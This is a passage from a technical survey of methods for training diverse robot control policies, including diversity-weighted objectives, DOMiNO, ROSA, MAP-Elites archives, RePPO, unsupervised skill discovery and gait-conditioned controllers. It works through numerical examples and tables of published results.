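where each sum covers all pairs of state and action. The result is 0 for policies that behave identically and 1 for policies that have no pairs in common. If two policies spend 20% of their time in exactly the same way, perhaps near the start and the goal, and the rest in different places, it is 0.8.

The score for a set of policies is

score = average reward + λ × average divergence over all pairs of policies

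where λ (lambda) sets how much reward to give up for variety. Suppose the robot can take a short route L, with an average reward of 1.0, or a detour D, with 0.8, and the two share no states. Two copies of L score 1.0 because their divergence is 0. The pair L and D scores 0.9 + λ, so the detour enters the set once λ exceeds 0.1. If the routes had 20% of their time in common, λ would have to exceed 0.125.

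There are only two good routes, so if a designer asks for three policies, the third must either duplicate one of the others or be worse, like W, which waits in a corner and earns no reward.

| Set | Average reward | Average divergence | Score, λ = 0.05 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L, L | 1.00 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L, L, D | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.97 | **1.27** | 2.27 |
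| L, D, W | 0.60 | 1 | 0.65 | 1.10 | **2.60** |

Once λ exceeds 1, the waiting robot scores better than a second copy of L. The designer can't tell from λ alone when this will happen, since it depends on which routes exist.

### Finding the set

Ghasemi and colleagues search for the best set with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. In each round, the algorithm calculates how much the score would rise if a policy spent slightly more time in each pair of state and action. It treats these numbers as an ordinary reward, finds the policies that maximise it, and moves the current policies part of the way towards them. For a set of two, the first policy's temporary reward is proportional to

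r + λ log₂( 2ρ₁ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂) )

The extra term is λ in places that only the first policy visits, 0 where both policies spend equal time, and negative where the second policy spends more time.

Each round only requires solving a linear program, which standard software does quickly. In a gridworld with four rooms, the algorithm took 27 seconds on average to find two policies, with an average reward of 13.2 and a divergence of 0.50. Projected gradient ascent, a more obvious method that has to correct each step to keep the occupancy measures physically possible, took about 25 minutes and did worse on both reward (−39.0) and divergence (0.34).

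Ghasemi and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches a point where no small change improves the score, but a better set of policies may exist. The algorithm can get stuck if two policies are identical, because the extra term in the formula above is then 0 everywhere they go and doesn't push them apart, however large λ is. Starting from random policies makes an exact match unlikely, but the term pushes only weakly on policies that become similar early on.

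In a gridworld of the same size but with nine smaller rooms, the robot could reach the goal through six sensible combinations of doors, so Ghasemi and colleagues asked for six policies. With λ at 2, several were nearly identical. Raising λ to 8 gave more variety and lowered the reward only slightly, though in the example they show, two pairs of policies still used the same doors. Around that value the average reward began to fall sharply, because in some trials the best set included policies that never reached the goal. Similarly, when the robot's moves often went astray in the four-room world, trying to reach the goal was risky, and the algorithm returned policies that stood still in different places.

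The small worlds allowed careful checks of the method, and the experiments show that the algorithm can find alternative policies. But nobody chose a policy from the sets, so the experiments don't show whether people would find one they wanted.

### Measuring difference on a robot

A program can list the few hundred states of a gridworld, but not the states of a robot, whose joints can take any position. In *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity*, Gangwani, Peng and Zhou (2020) instead use recorded experience to estimate how much more often one policy visits a situation than another does. They turn this ratio into an extra reward, which is 0 where the other policy never goes and about −0.35 where both spend equal time. A group of policies trained this way for a simulated seven-joint arm learned to put a peg in a hole with the arm in different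 positions.

However, the divergence between occupancy measures checks whether two policies visit the same states, not how far apart those states are. Two paths down the same corridor, one cell apart, can therefore get the maximum divergence of 1, the same as two paths through opposite ends of the building. Fu, Du and colleagues found in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* that existing measures can give high diversity scores to policies that look the same to a person.

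A measure based on distance avoids this problem but may miss other differences. For example, comparing each joint's average position and velocity over a run may not distinguish a trot, in which diagonal legs move together, from a pace, in which the legs on each side move together. Each leg may go through the same cycle in both gaits, so the averages could be almost equal even though the gaits look different. A designer who knows which differences matter can specify them directly, as in the archive methods in the next section.

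### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

DOMiNO, a method from Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, replaces the weight λ with a minimum level of performance. It looks for n policies that

maximise diversity, subject to return(πᵢ) ≥ α × v* for every policy πᵢ

Here v* is the best possible return and α is a fraction the designer chooses, such as 0.9. In the two-route example, a minimum of 75% allows both L and D but excludes the waiting robot, however different its behaviour is.

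DOMiNO trains all the policies at once. The first maximises only the task reward, and its return serves as the estimate of v*. Each of the others maximises

diversity reward + μ × task reward

The multiplier μ (mu) rises while a policy is below the minimum and falls while it is above. A poor policy therefore learns mainly to do the task, while a good one learns mainly to differ from the others. Microsoft Research's program for balancing style and task performance, described earlier, adjusts its weights in much the same way.

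The diversity reward compares averages of features, in this case joint positions and velocities. Suppose one policy lifts the robot's left foot by 10 centimetres on average, and the most similar policy in the set lifts it by 2. The first policy then earns extra reward for lifting the foot even higher. This could continue until the behaviour became extreme, so Zahavy and colleagues also tried a version with a target distance. It multiplies the diversity reward by 1 − (distance/target)³, which is 0.875 at half the target distance, 0 at the target and negative beyond it.

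DOMiNO was tested mainly on a simulated two-legged walker that had to stand up. With α at 0.9 and ten policies, it found policies that stood on both legs, stood on either leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, spread the legs, or stamped. Lowering α produced more variety, as expected, since more policies then qualify.

The set was also useful when conditions changed. Zahavy and colleagues altered the robot or its environment, for example by disabling two joints for short periods. They ran each of the ten policies ten times and kept the one that did best. Under large changes, that policy earned about 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained only on the task. A real robot would need 100 trial runs to choose a policy this way, and some of them could end in falls.

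### Choosing between a weight and a minimum

As in Microsoft Research's program, a minimum is easier to interpret than a weight λ, whose effect depends on the size of the rewards and on which alternatives exist. When Zahavy and colleagues tried a fixed weight on the standing task, small changes in it made the results jump from varied policies that did the task badly to good policies with little variety.

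In the two-route example, the second policy switches completely from L to D as λ passes 0.1. No value of λ produces anything in between, because a partial switch always scores less than one of the two extremes. With a minimum of 90% instead, the second policy takes the detour half the time and earns exactly 0.9. A constrained problem can therefore have a solution that no fixed weight would give. The designer may not want this solution, though, since a video of one run would show only one of the two routes.

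Each form also depends on the numbers chosen for the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, λ must be too, but α can stay the same. Adding 10 to the return of both routes doesn't affect the choice of λ, but it raises the detour's share of the best return from 80% to 98%, so a minimum of 90% would now allow the detour. Negative returns cause a worse problem. If the best return is −10, 90% of it is −9, which no policy can reach. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) therefore states the rule only for positive returns. A designer with negative returns could instead set the minimum a fixed amount below the best return, such as 2 points.

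Keeping 90% of the return is a lenient requirement for a walking robot. In the earlier example, the tracking reward was at most 1.5 per step and the penalties came to about 0.13, so a policy could double all its penalties and still keep just over 90% of the total. This leaves room for different styles, which may be welcome. But a policy that falls halfway through one run in five also keeps about 90% of the return, so falls need a separate limit.

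Neither form corrects a seriously faulty reward. Under participant P25's reward in the food-and-water experiment, the best policy was to drink forever. A set of near-optimal policies would mostly contain different ways of drinking. The method works when the written reward is incomplete but sensible enough that a person would want at least some of the high-scoring policies.

Some methods combine the two forms by giving a diversity bonus only to policies that already do the task. SMERL, an earlier method, gives it when a policy's return is above the minimum, and *DiscoDemo* (2026), which generates varied demonstrations for robots to imitate, gives it only for successful attempts. This removes the incentive to fail in an unusual way, but the designer still has to choose the size of the bonus. In Zahavy and colleagues' tests, SMERL could match DOMiNO's best results on the standing task, but the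 bonus size that worked best for sets of ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes. *PROMO* (2026), a study of quadruped robots, likewise found that a diversity term helped but no single weight was best on every measure.

### When the policies come out nearly alike

A minimum return ensures that the policies are good, provided training satisfies it, but it can't ensure that they differ. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) found that constrained methods often return very similar policies on complex tasks such as handling objects with a robot arm. They attribute this to too little exploration. The diversity reward can only favour behaviours the robot has tried, so if the robot never finds a second way to do the task during training, all the policies end up using the first.

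Standard training explores by adding a little randomness to each action, and over many steps this randomness tends to cancel out. Suppose it shifts a robot's hand 1 centimetre left or right at each of 100 steps. The hand typically ends up about 10 centimetres from where it would have been, whereas 100 shifts in the same direction would move it a metre. Going round the other side of an obstacle takes a consistent change over many steps, which step-by-step randomness rarely produces. The minimum return makes this harder, because the first clumsy attempts at a new approach usually score badly.

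Braun and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. The first explores whole trajectories (complete paths of motion) to find varied ones that do the task. The second trains ordinary policies, which choose each action from what the robot senses at that moment, because a fixed path can't respond if an object slips or someone bumps the arm. They aim for a more diverse set of policies, but given Fu and colleagues' finding, a higher diversity score doesn't guarantee that a person would see more variety, so the designer still needs to watch the policies.

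*MotionDisco* (2026) applies a similar sequence of steps to a real robot. It describes a search, guided by a language model, for ways a humanoid can climb over obstacles and move objects. The search penalises duplicate plans, and for the same task it found several that differed in which hand or foot touched which surface, a difference a person can easily see on video. The researchers then trained policies to follow these motions and ran them on a real humanoid without further training. The robot succeeded several times in a row on every task they tried.

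### Training for several possible rewards

A designer may have some idea of what the unwritten preference could be. A robot's owner might care most about speed or about quiet, for example. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over reward functions. Their method, called ROSA, makes several attempts at the task, draws a reward function from the distribution, and counts only the attempt that scores best under it:

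score = average over reward functions R of ( max over n attempts of R(attempt) )

Suppose the owner is equally likely to want route L or route D, and a route earns 1 if it is the preferred one and 0 otherwise. A policy that always takes L scores 0.5 on average. A policy that picks a route at random for each of two attempts has a 75% chance of taking the preferred one at least once, so its better attempt scores 0.75 on average. With only one attempt, both policies would score 0.5.

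GX-Chen and colleagues proved that if the reward functions are equally likely and each has its own single best action, the best policy chooses equally among those actions. This holds for any number of attempts from two upwards. When some rewards are more likely than others, the number of attempts matters:

| Probability of each reward | Attempts | How often the best policy chooses each option |
|---|---|---|
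| 80%, 20% | 2 | 80%, 20% |
| 80%, 20% | 4 | 61%, 39% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 2 | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 8 | 41%, 35%, 24% |

With two attempts, the policy ignores a preference that has a 10% chance of being the right one. A designer who wants to cover unlikely preferences therefore needs more attempts.

One experiment used two exactly opposite rewards. Ordinary training averaged them to zero and learned nothing, while ROSA learned to produce the answers each reward favoured. In another, a small language model was trained on mathematics problems with four rewards, each for correct answers in a different length range. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA's answers covered all four ranges and were correct just as often.

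*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a special case of this idea. It scores each answer on several measures, combines the scores using random weights, and rewards the best of several answers. On a question-answering task, the best of three answers scored 0.779, compared with 0.741 for a standard training method. Tripling the number of answers that the standard method generated in training raised its score only to 0.763. The same approach could in principle apply to a walking robot, with random weights on effort, smoothness and foot height.

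ROSA has an advantage over comparing occupancy measures because it counts variety only if some plausible reward would favour it. A second path one cell away from the first adds nothing unless the owner might care about that cell. But the designer has to list the plausible rewards, and ROSA does not try to cover a preference that nobody thought of. Inverse reward design, covered earlier, could supply the list, since it calculates how likely each candidate reward is.

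GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA on simple choices and language models, not on robots, and their theory covers single decisions. A robot makes thousands of decisions in a run. It would have to commit to one style at the start, since switching between a trot and a pace at every step would probably make it fall. ROSA also trains one policy that varies between attempts, so a designer who wanted separate candidates would have to extract them from that policy.

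### Can a diversity bonus favour worse policies?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity bonuses can rank a worse policy above a better one. In their example, actions A and B each earn 1 and action C earns 0. The bonus multiplies an action's reward by the share of other attempts that took a different action. A policy that takes A 99% of the time and C otherwise has an average reward of 0.99 but scores 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. A policy that splits equally between A and C has an average reward of only 0.5 but scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The best policy, which splits equally between A and B, scores 0.5. This bonus therefore gives the best policy the highest score, but it can lead training through worse policies first.

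*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in training groups of policies. The starting formula adds up the quality of all the policies and, for each pair, subtracts a penalty for similar behaviour. For two identical policies, the penalty is the square root of the product of their qualities. Four identical policies of quality 1 therefore score 4 − 6 = −2. Making one of them almost useless raises the score to about 0, because three of the six penalties nearly disappear. In training, this pushed policies into degenerate behaviour from which they couldn't easily recover. Hedayatian and colleagues solved the problem by fixing the weight on each policy's task reward at 1, so that no policy is rewarded for getting worse at the task.

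The argument is weaker against a bonus added to the reward, as in Ghasemi and colleagues' method. GX-Chen and colleagues accept that adding the bonus can reduce the distortion, but object mainly that its size is hard to set. The gridworld results and the tests on the standing walker support that objection.

The ranking also matters less when a person will choose from the set. GX-Chen and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward, which makes sense if every attempt counts, but a designer who picks one candidate cares about the best one available. With λ above 0.5, the two-route formula ranks a set containing L and the waiting robot above two copies of L. The mixed set has half the average reward, but the designer can choose L from either set and loses only the time it takes to reject the waiting robot. The loss is greater when a useless policy takes the place of a good alternative, or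 when testing it could damage the robot.

A minimum return limits the misranking but doesn't remove it. DOMiNO may still rank the worse of two policies that pass the minimum higher because it is more distinctive, but the loss in return can't exceed the margin the designer allowed. This makes a minimum the safer default for a robot with a sensible task reward. If the designer has already trained a set with a bonus, discarding every policy below a chosen return gives much of the same protection, although training the discarded policies took time and few candidates may remain.

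## Filling an archive with behaviours that differ in chosen ways

DOMiNO compares policies by their average joint positions and velocities, and occupancy-based methods compare them by the states they visit. A designer may want policies to differ in a more specific way, such as how much a robot relies on each leg. In quality-diversity methods, the designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarise how a policy behaves, and the method searches for a good policy at each combination of values.

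Novelty search, an older related method, selects policies only for how different they are. It compares the descriptor of each new policy with those of the policies already found, and favours the policies furthest from the rest. Paolo (2022), in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, explains that it ignores any reward it finds. This helps it explore quickly when rewards are rare, but a new way of falling counts as much as a new way of walking. Paolo's method, SERENE, adds a second stage that improves any policy found to earn a reward.

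### How MAP-Elites fills an archive

MAP-Elites, the best-known quality-diversity method, keeps the best policy of each kind. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used it to prepare a robot for damage, and *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) presents it as a general search method. It works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a descriptor and a performance measure, and divides the range of the descriptor into cells.
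2. The program generates random controllers, simulates them, and records the descriptor and performance of each.
3. It stores each controller in the cell that matches its descriptor, unless the cell already contains a better one.
4. It picks a stored controller at random, makes a slightly altered copy, simulates the copy and stores it by the same rule.
5. It repeats step 4, often millions of times.

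Suppose a designer wants varied gaits for a four-legged robot. The two descriptors are the share of time the front feet spend on the ground and the share of time the hind feet do. Each share is low (below a third), middle or high (above two thirds), which gives nine cells. Performance is speed in metres per second.

| Gait | Origin | Front feet | Hind feet | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
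| A | Random | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | Fills an empty cell |
| B | Random | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | Fills an empty cell |
| C | Altered copy of A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.20 | Replaces A |
| D | Altered copy of B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | Fills an empty cell |
| E | Altered copy of D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | Replaces B |
| F | Altered copy of C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Discarded, since E is faster |

The archive now contains three gaits:

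| | Hind feet low | Hind feet middle | Hind feet high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Front feet high** | – | – | C, 0.20 |
| **Front feet middle** | – | E, 0.50 | – |
| **Front feet low** | – | D, 0.25 | – |

The usual measure of success is the sum of the performances in all cells, which is 0.95 here. It rises when the search fills a new cell or improves an old one.

The fastest gait, E, came from D, which was slower than its parent. A search that kept only the fastest gait would have thrown D away. One reason Cully and colleagues give for searching all the cells at once is that a small change to a good solution of one kind often produces a good solution of another kind.

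The cell boundaries are arbitrary, though. Two gaits with front-foot values of 0.32 and 0.34 would get separate cells even if nobody could tell them apart, while gaits at 0.35 and 0.65 would compete for the same one. The program also discarded F, although it was twice as fast as C.

### A six-legged robot that lost its legs

Cully and colleagues' robot had six legs and 18 motors. A gait consisted of 36 numbers that set when and how far each joint moved, and its performance was the distance covered in five seconds. The descriptor was the share of time each leg touched the ground, with five possible values per leg, so the archive had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated gaits, which took about two weeks on one multi-core computer, the search had filled roughly 13,000 cells.

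When the real robot breaks, it uses the archive to decide what to try. It starts with the gait that was fastest in simulation and measures how fast that gait is now. It then lowers its predictions for similar gaits. Ignoring measurement noise, the rule after one test is

new prediction = speed in the archive − similarity × shortfall

Suppose the archive predicts 0.32 metres per second for the first gait, but the damaged robot reaches 0.12, a shortfall of 0.20. For a gait with a similarity of 0.8 to the first, the predicted speed drops from 0.30 to 0.14. For one with a similarity of 0.1, it drops from 0.26 to 0.24, so the robot tries that gait next. The full method also favours gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best remaining prediction.

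Cully and colleagues tested the robot with one leg shortened by half, one leg unpowered, one leg missing, or two legs missing. Across these four conditions, the robot took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds to find a gait that worked. The median speeds were between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait on the damaged robot. Without the archive, a standard search over the 36 numbers found no working gait.

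The robot chose its gait by measuring speed, which a program can do. A designer choosing by eye can't watch the whole archive, because 13,000 five-second clips would take 18 hours. They would have to use the descriptor to narrow it down, for example by watching only the gaits that barely use one leg.

### Archives of neural networks

Random changes work reasonably well on 36 numbers, but a neural network has many thousands, and most random changes to it are useless. Later methods such as PGA-ME and DCRL-ME therefore produce some new policies by reinforcement learning and the rest by random variation.

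Large networks also take up a lot of memory when an archive holds a thousand of them. *Quality-Diversity with Limited Resources* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents RefQD, which shares the early layers of the network among all the policies and stores only the last layers separately. This cut graphics-card memory to 16% of the usual amount on simulated robots and 3.7% on Atari video games, with similar results. But whenever training changes the shared layers, the stored policies may stop behaving as recorded, so RefQD has to retest them at intervals.

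Hedayatian and colleagues later compared RefQD with ordinary training on four Atari games. RefQD's archives covered a wide range of behaviour, but its policies scored far lower than those from ordinary training. In Seaquest, a submarine game, RefQD's best policy averaged 511 points, compared with 1,907 for the best of eight policies trained separately with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

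### A small set of policies that repel each other

Hedayatian and colleagues' own method, RePPO, published in October 2026, does without an archive. It trains a fixed number of policies together and pushes them apart. The starting formula, described earlier, includes a penalty for each pair of similar policies:

penalty = √(f₁ f₂) × exp(−d² / ℓ²)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the qualities of the two policies, d is the distance between their descriptors on a rescaled axis, and ℓ sets how far the repulsion reaches. With ℓ² at 0.1 and both qualities at 1, the penalty is 0.90 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.5, so policies that already differ clearly have little effect on each other.

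RePPO turns this penalty into a reward that an ordinary learning algorithm can use. If one policy keeps the robot's left foot on the ground 50% of the time and a similar policy 60%, the first gets extra reward for each time step with that foot raised, and the second for each time step with it down. RePPO recalculates these bonuses after each round of training. The method works only for descriptors that are sums or averages over time steps, such as foot contact.

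The main tests used four simulated robots and 32 policies, with foot contact as the descriptor. The table compares RePPO with 32 separately trained PPO policies and with DCRL-ME, the archive method that came closest overall. The number of distinct behaviours is an effective count, which is 1 if all the descriptors are the same.

| Task | Mean return, RePPO | Mean return, DCRL-ME | Mean return, separate PPO | Distinct behaviours, RePPO | Distinct behaviours, DCRL-ME | Distinct behaviours, separate PPO |
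|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,011 | 1,174 | 3,683 | 1.82 | 2.69 | 1.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,419 | 4,471 | 9,125 | 6.02 | 5.55 | 1.04 |
| Humanoid | 6,130 | 4,263 | 6,744 | 6.38 | 3.27 | 1.28 |
| Walker2D | 4,035 | 3,214 | 6,191 | 4.59 | 5.21 | 1.15 |

Repeating the same training run may give a designer little choice of gaits. With separate PPO, 32 different random starts gave barely more than one distinct behaviour on all four robots.

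RePPO had the best product of mean return and diversity on every task, but on some tasks its variety came with much lower returns. On HalfCheetah, its mean return was less than half that of separate PPO, although its best policy came close, at 9,536 against 10,185. The figures also include mediocre policies, because Hedayatian and colleagues counted any policy that earned at least 10% of the best return on the task, or 25% on Ant. DOMiNO used a much higher threshold of 90% for its standing walker. Another archive method, PPGA, had higher mean and best returns than RePPO on Humanoid, but less than half the variety.

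RePPO used as much simulation as most of the archive methods, 2.05 billion steps per task, while PPGA used 2.74 billion. That is 64 million steps for each of RePPO's 32 policies, about as many as an ordinary training run. RePPO's advantage is that it leaves fewer networks to store and inspect. A person can watch 32 videos in a few minutes, whereas DCRL-ME kept up to 1,024 policies. Hedayatian and colleagues still recommend an archive for broad coverage of every possible behaviour.

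### Skills without a task reward

Unsupervised skill discovery removes both the task reward and the hand-picked descriptor. The best-known method is DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need". It gives the policy a skill number as an extra input and trains a classifier to guess that number from what the robot does. The policy earns more when the guess is easier:

reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

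Here q(z | s) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct skill z in situation s, and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is log(0.1/0.1) = 0 when the classifier can only guess. It reaches its maximum of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, when the classifier is certain and correct.

This formula also explains why many of the skills are useless to a designer. Nothing in the reward favours moving, staying upright or looking sensible, so a robot that lies on the floor in ten different poses can earn the maximum at every step. Ten good gaits would probably earn less, because they pass through some of the same poses.

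Newer methods again use some of the designer's knowledge. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) describes a method that reaches a wider range of states partly by using priors that the user specifies. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) combines unsupervised discovery with quality-diversity on a physical robot. The robot learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, and the method trains each skill on runs predicted by that model, which reduces the practice needed on hardware. Learning on a real robot removes the sim-to-real gap, but someone still has to find out which skills are useful.

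### What the descriptor leaves out

The main objection to archive methods is that the descriptor is itself a specification. A designer who couldn't write down the right reward still has to specify which differences between behaviours matter, and the search ignores any that are left out.

For example, foot contact, the descriptor in most of these experiments, may not distinguish a trot from a pace. Each foot can spend half its time on the ground in both gaits, so the two would share a cell. MAP-Elites would keep only the faster gait, and a designer who wanted a trot might never see one. Average joint positions may have the same problem.

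One fix is to add descriptors for the timing between the legs, but this quickly enlarges the archive. With five values per descriptor, the four foot-contact shares give 625 cells, and adding the timing of three legs relative to the fourth raises that to 78,125.

A descriptor can also produce differences that nobody wants. Hedayatian and colleagues found many policies in the Ant archives that stood almost still with different legs raised. Their foot contacts differed, so they filled different cells, and they earned enough reward for staying upright to look acceptable. The researchers therefore set a higher minimum return for that robot.

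Choosing a descriptor is easier than writing a reward. A designer who suspects that foot height matters can add it to the descriptor and decide after seeing the results how high is best and how much height matters compared with speed. Adding it to a reward requires making those decisions first. In tests of recovery from damage, Cully and colleagues got similar results with other descriptors, including six numbers picked at random from 63. But their robot needed only a fast gait, and many descriptors will spread gaits out enough to include one. If a designer wants a particular style, the descriptor has to separate that style from faster alternatives.

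### Learning the descriptor from people

People can often tell that two gaits look alike without being able to say why. In October 2023, two teams independently proposed learning the descriptor from such judgements. Unlike preferences, similarity judgements don't indicate which gait is better.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, call their method QDHF. A person sees three solutions and chooses whether the second or third is more like the first. The program then learns a formula that turns each solution into a few numbers. If the person picks the second, the error is

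max(0, m + D₁₂ − D₁₃)

D₁₂ and D₁₃ are the distances from the first solution's numbers to those of the second and third, and m is a margin. If m is 0.1, D₁₂ is 0.5 and D₁₃ is 0.3, the error is 0.3. Training reduces the error by moving the first two solutions closer together or the third further from the first. QDHF updates the formula four times as MAP-Elites finds better solutions, because judgements about the early, random solutions may not apply to later ones.

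In DivHF (Wang, Xue and colleagues, *Diversity from Human Feedback*, 2025), people judge which two of three runs are most alike and which two differ most. From these judgements, DivHF trains a neural network to compute the descriptor from the whole run.

A program, not a person, answered every question in both sets of experiments by comparing the values of a descriptor that the researchers had written. For DivHF, that descriptor was foot contact, and the program judged 25,000 sets of three runs. The table compares the descriptor learned from these judgements with one learned from the data alone. Accuracy is how often a learned descriptor ranked all three pairs in a set correctly by similarity, which guessing would achieve 17% of the time. The archive score is the total performance over all cells, as a percentage of what MAP-Elites achieved with the true descriptor.

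| Simulated robot | Accuracy, DivHF | Accuracy, data alone | Archive score, DivHF | Archive score, data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 56% | 17% | 33% | 29% |
| Walker2D | 66% | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Ant | 72% | 37% | 35% | 3% |
| Humanoid | 31% | 25% | 48% | 40% |

The judgements helped on every robot, but the archives were still at most half as good as those built with the true descriptor. DivHF scored higher than QDHF on three of the four robots.

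Ding and colleagues tested QDHF on a simulated ten-joint arm with 1,000 judgements, and on a robot in a maze with 200. Their conclusion that QDHF closely matches the true descriptor holds only when every solution found during the search is counted. On the arm, those solutions covered 77% of the possible positions, compared with 80% for the true descriptor, but the final archive covered only 60%. In the maze, the final archive covered 27%, compared with 53% for the true descriptor. A designer choosing from the final archive would therefore miss many of the behaviours the search found.

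Real people would also make mistakes. When Ding and colleagues reversed 5% of the judgements at random, coverage in the arm's final archive hardly changed. Reversing 20% reduced coverage from 60% to 38%.

QDHF used human judgements only in a third task, generating varied images from a text prompt, and even there the judgements came from a model trained on people's earlier ones. In a survey, QDHF's images were rated more diverse than the standard ones in 67% of responses and preferred in 58%. For one prompt, an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people saw more variety in QDHF's images, but more than half preferred the standard ones.

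These experiments show that a program can partly recover a descriptor that someone could have written down. They don't test the harder case, in which people see a difference that nobody has managed to define. At 30 seconds per question, people would need about eight hours to make 1,000 judgements and about 208 hours to make 25,000. Wang and colleagues name the number of questions as a limitation.

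A quicker check is to save several policies from the same cell and watch them side by side. If they look clearly different, the descriptor doesn't capture that difference, and the designer can add a number that measures it before running the full search.

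## Training one policy whose behaviour can be adjusted afterwards

An archive keeps a separate policy for each style. A designer can instead train a single policy with extra inputs that set the style, such as a number for how high the feet should swing. During training, a program changes these inputs at random and adjusts the reward to match, so the policy learns a different behaviour for each value. Afterwards the designer can change an input and see the result within seconds, without retraining.

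The extra inputs can be properties of the gait, the weights of the reward terms, or a code calculated from a completely new reward.

### Gait parameters as inputs

*Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) is the best-known early example. It describes a controller for the Unitree Go1 quadruped and builds on earlier work with two-legged robots. Besides the commanded speed and direction, the policy takes eight numbers as input. Three set the timing between the feet, and the others set the stepping frequency, body height, body pitch, stance width and height of the foot swing.

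Making a policy adjustable needs only a small change to the reward. Yang and colleagues' reward, listed earlier, has a fixed target for body height. Margolis and Agrawal make this target an input to the policy and draw new values for it during each run. The policy also has three timing inputs, which are fractions of a stride. If all three are 0, the four feet land together in a hopping gait called a pronk. Setting one of them to 0.5 gives a trot, a pace or a bound (where the front feet land together and then the hind feet), depending on which one is set.

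Each new input needs a reward term that doesn't conflict with the task. For stance width, Margolis and Agrawal calculate where each foot should land, given the speed, the timing and the requested width. Simply rewarding a constant distance between the left and right feet would penalise the robot in fast turns, when its feet have to move sideways relative to each other.

They also multiply the task reward by the penalties instead of adding them:

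reward = task reward × exp(0.02 × penalties)

The penalties are negative, so they shrink the reward but can't push it below zero. In the earlier example where falling scored best, walking received a reward of 0.961 and penalties of 1.0 per step. Even if the 0.02 in this formula were 1, walking would score 0.35 per step and standing about 0.02, so walking would score highest.

The table compares four settings of this policy with a second policy trained without the gait inputs or their reward terms. The power figures come from simulation. Tracking is the share of the maximum reward on flat ground, and survival is the share of a ten-second run that the robot completed on ground with platforms up to 16 centimetres high.

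| Gait | Power at 1 m/s | Power at 3 m/s | Speed tracking | Turn tracking | Survival on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 24 W | 98 W | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Pace | 25 W | 99 W | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Bound | 39 W | 127 W | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Pronk | 43 W | 112 W | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| No gait inputs | 35 W | 102 W | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The policy without gait inputs followed commands best on flat ground, especially when it had to run and turn fast at the same time. But the policy with gait inputs, when set to trot, used less power and lasted slightly longer on the platforms, although both policies had trained only on flat ground. On the real robot, a person with a remote control made the robot lift its feet higher to climb stairs and lower its body to pass under a 22-centimetre-high bar. The robot can't choose these settings itself, so a person has to adjust them for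 each new situation.

### Eleven gaits and a second policy that chooses between them

Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, automate the choice. Their first policy can walk with any of 11 gaits on slopes, stairs, gaps and rough ground. Each leg has a simulated oscillator, a clock that moves the foot through its cycle, and strong links between the four oscillators hold them at the right offsets for the gait. The policy controls only the frequency and length of the steps, the body height, the foot clearance and how far forward the feet land. The reward therefore needs only seven terms, and none of them concerns style or keeping to a gait.

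The researchers then freeze this policy and train a second one to pick a gait at each moment. Training the first policy takes a few hours on one graphics card, but training a selector takes only minutes, so they could afford to try many criteria. The three main selectors minimised power, rotation of the body and joint acceleration. On a simulated obstacle course, each used several gaits, including one that the other two did not:

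- **Least power:** the lateral sequence walk, in which each front foot lands after the hind foot on the same side.
- **Least body rotation:** the trot.
- **Least joint acceleration:** the amble, another gait in which the feet land one at a time.

At higher speeds, all three relied more on bounding gaits. Each did best on its own criterion.

Bellegarda and Ijspeert also trained selectors to maximise quantities that designers normally want to keep low. These selectors often chose the pronk, which tilts the body on difficult ground and needs high joint acceleration to jump. The selector that maximised power often chose gallops and wasted energy by switching gaits frequently, even though its reward penalised switching. Training for the opposite goal is an easy way to check a criterion, because if the selectors that minimise and maximise it choose the same gaits, the criterion doesn't distinguish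 between gaits.

Each of the 11 gaits was best, or within 5% of the best, in at least one combination of terrain, difficulty, speed and measure. But the three main measures give 420 combinations, so a mediocre gait could reach that level in a few by luck. A more useful finding is that the trot, which ordinary training usually produces, used the least energy in only about a quarter of cases.

A new criterion changes only which gait the robot uses. The frozen policy still sets step length and body height as it learned to under its original reward. A designer can override some of these values by hand, and the robot could still climb stairs with foot clearance set to twice the highest value used in training.

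### Reward weights as inputs

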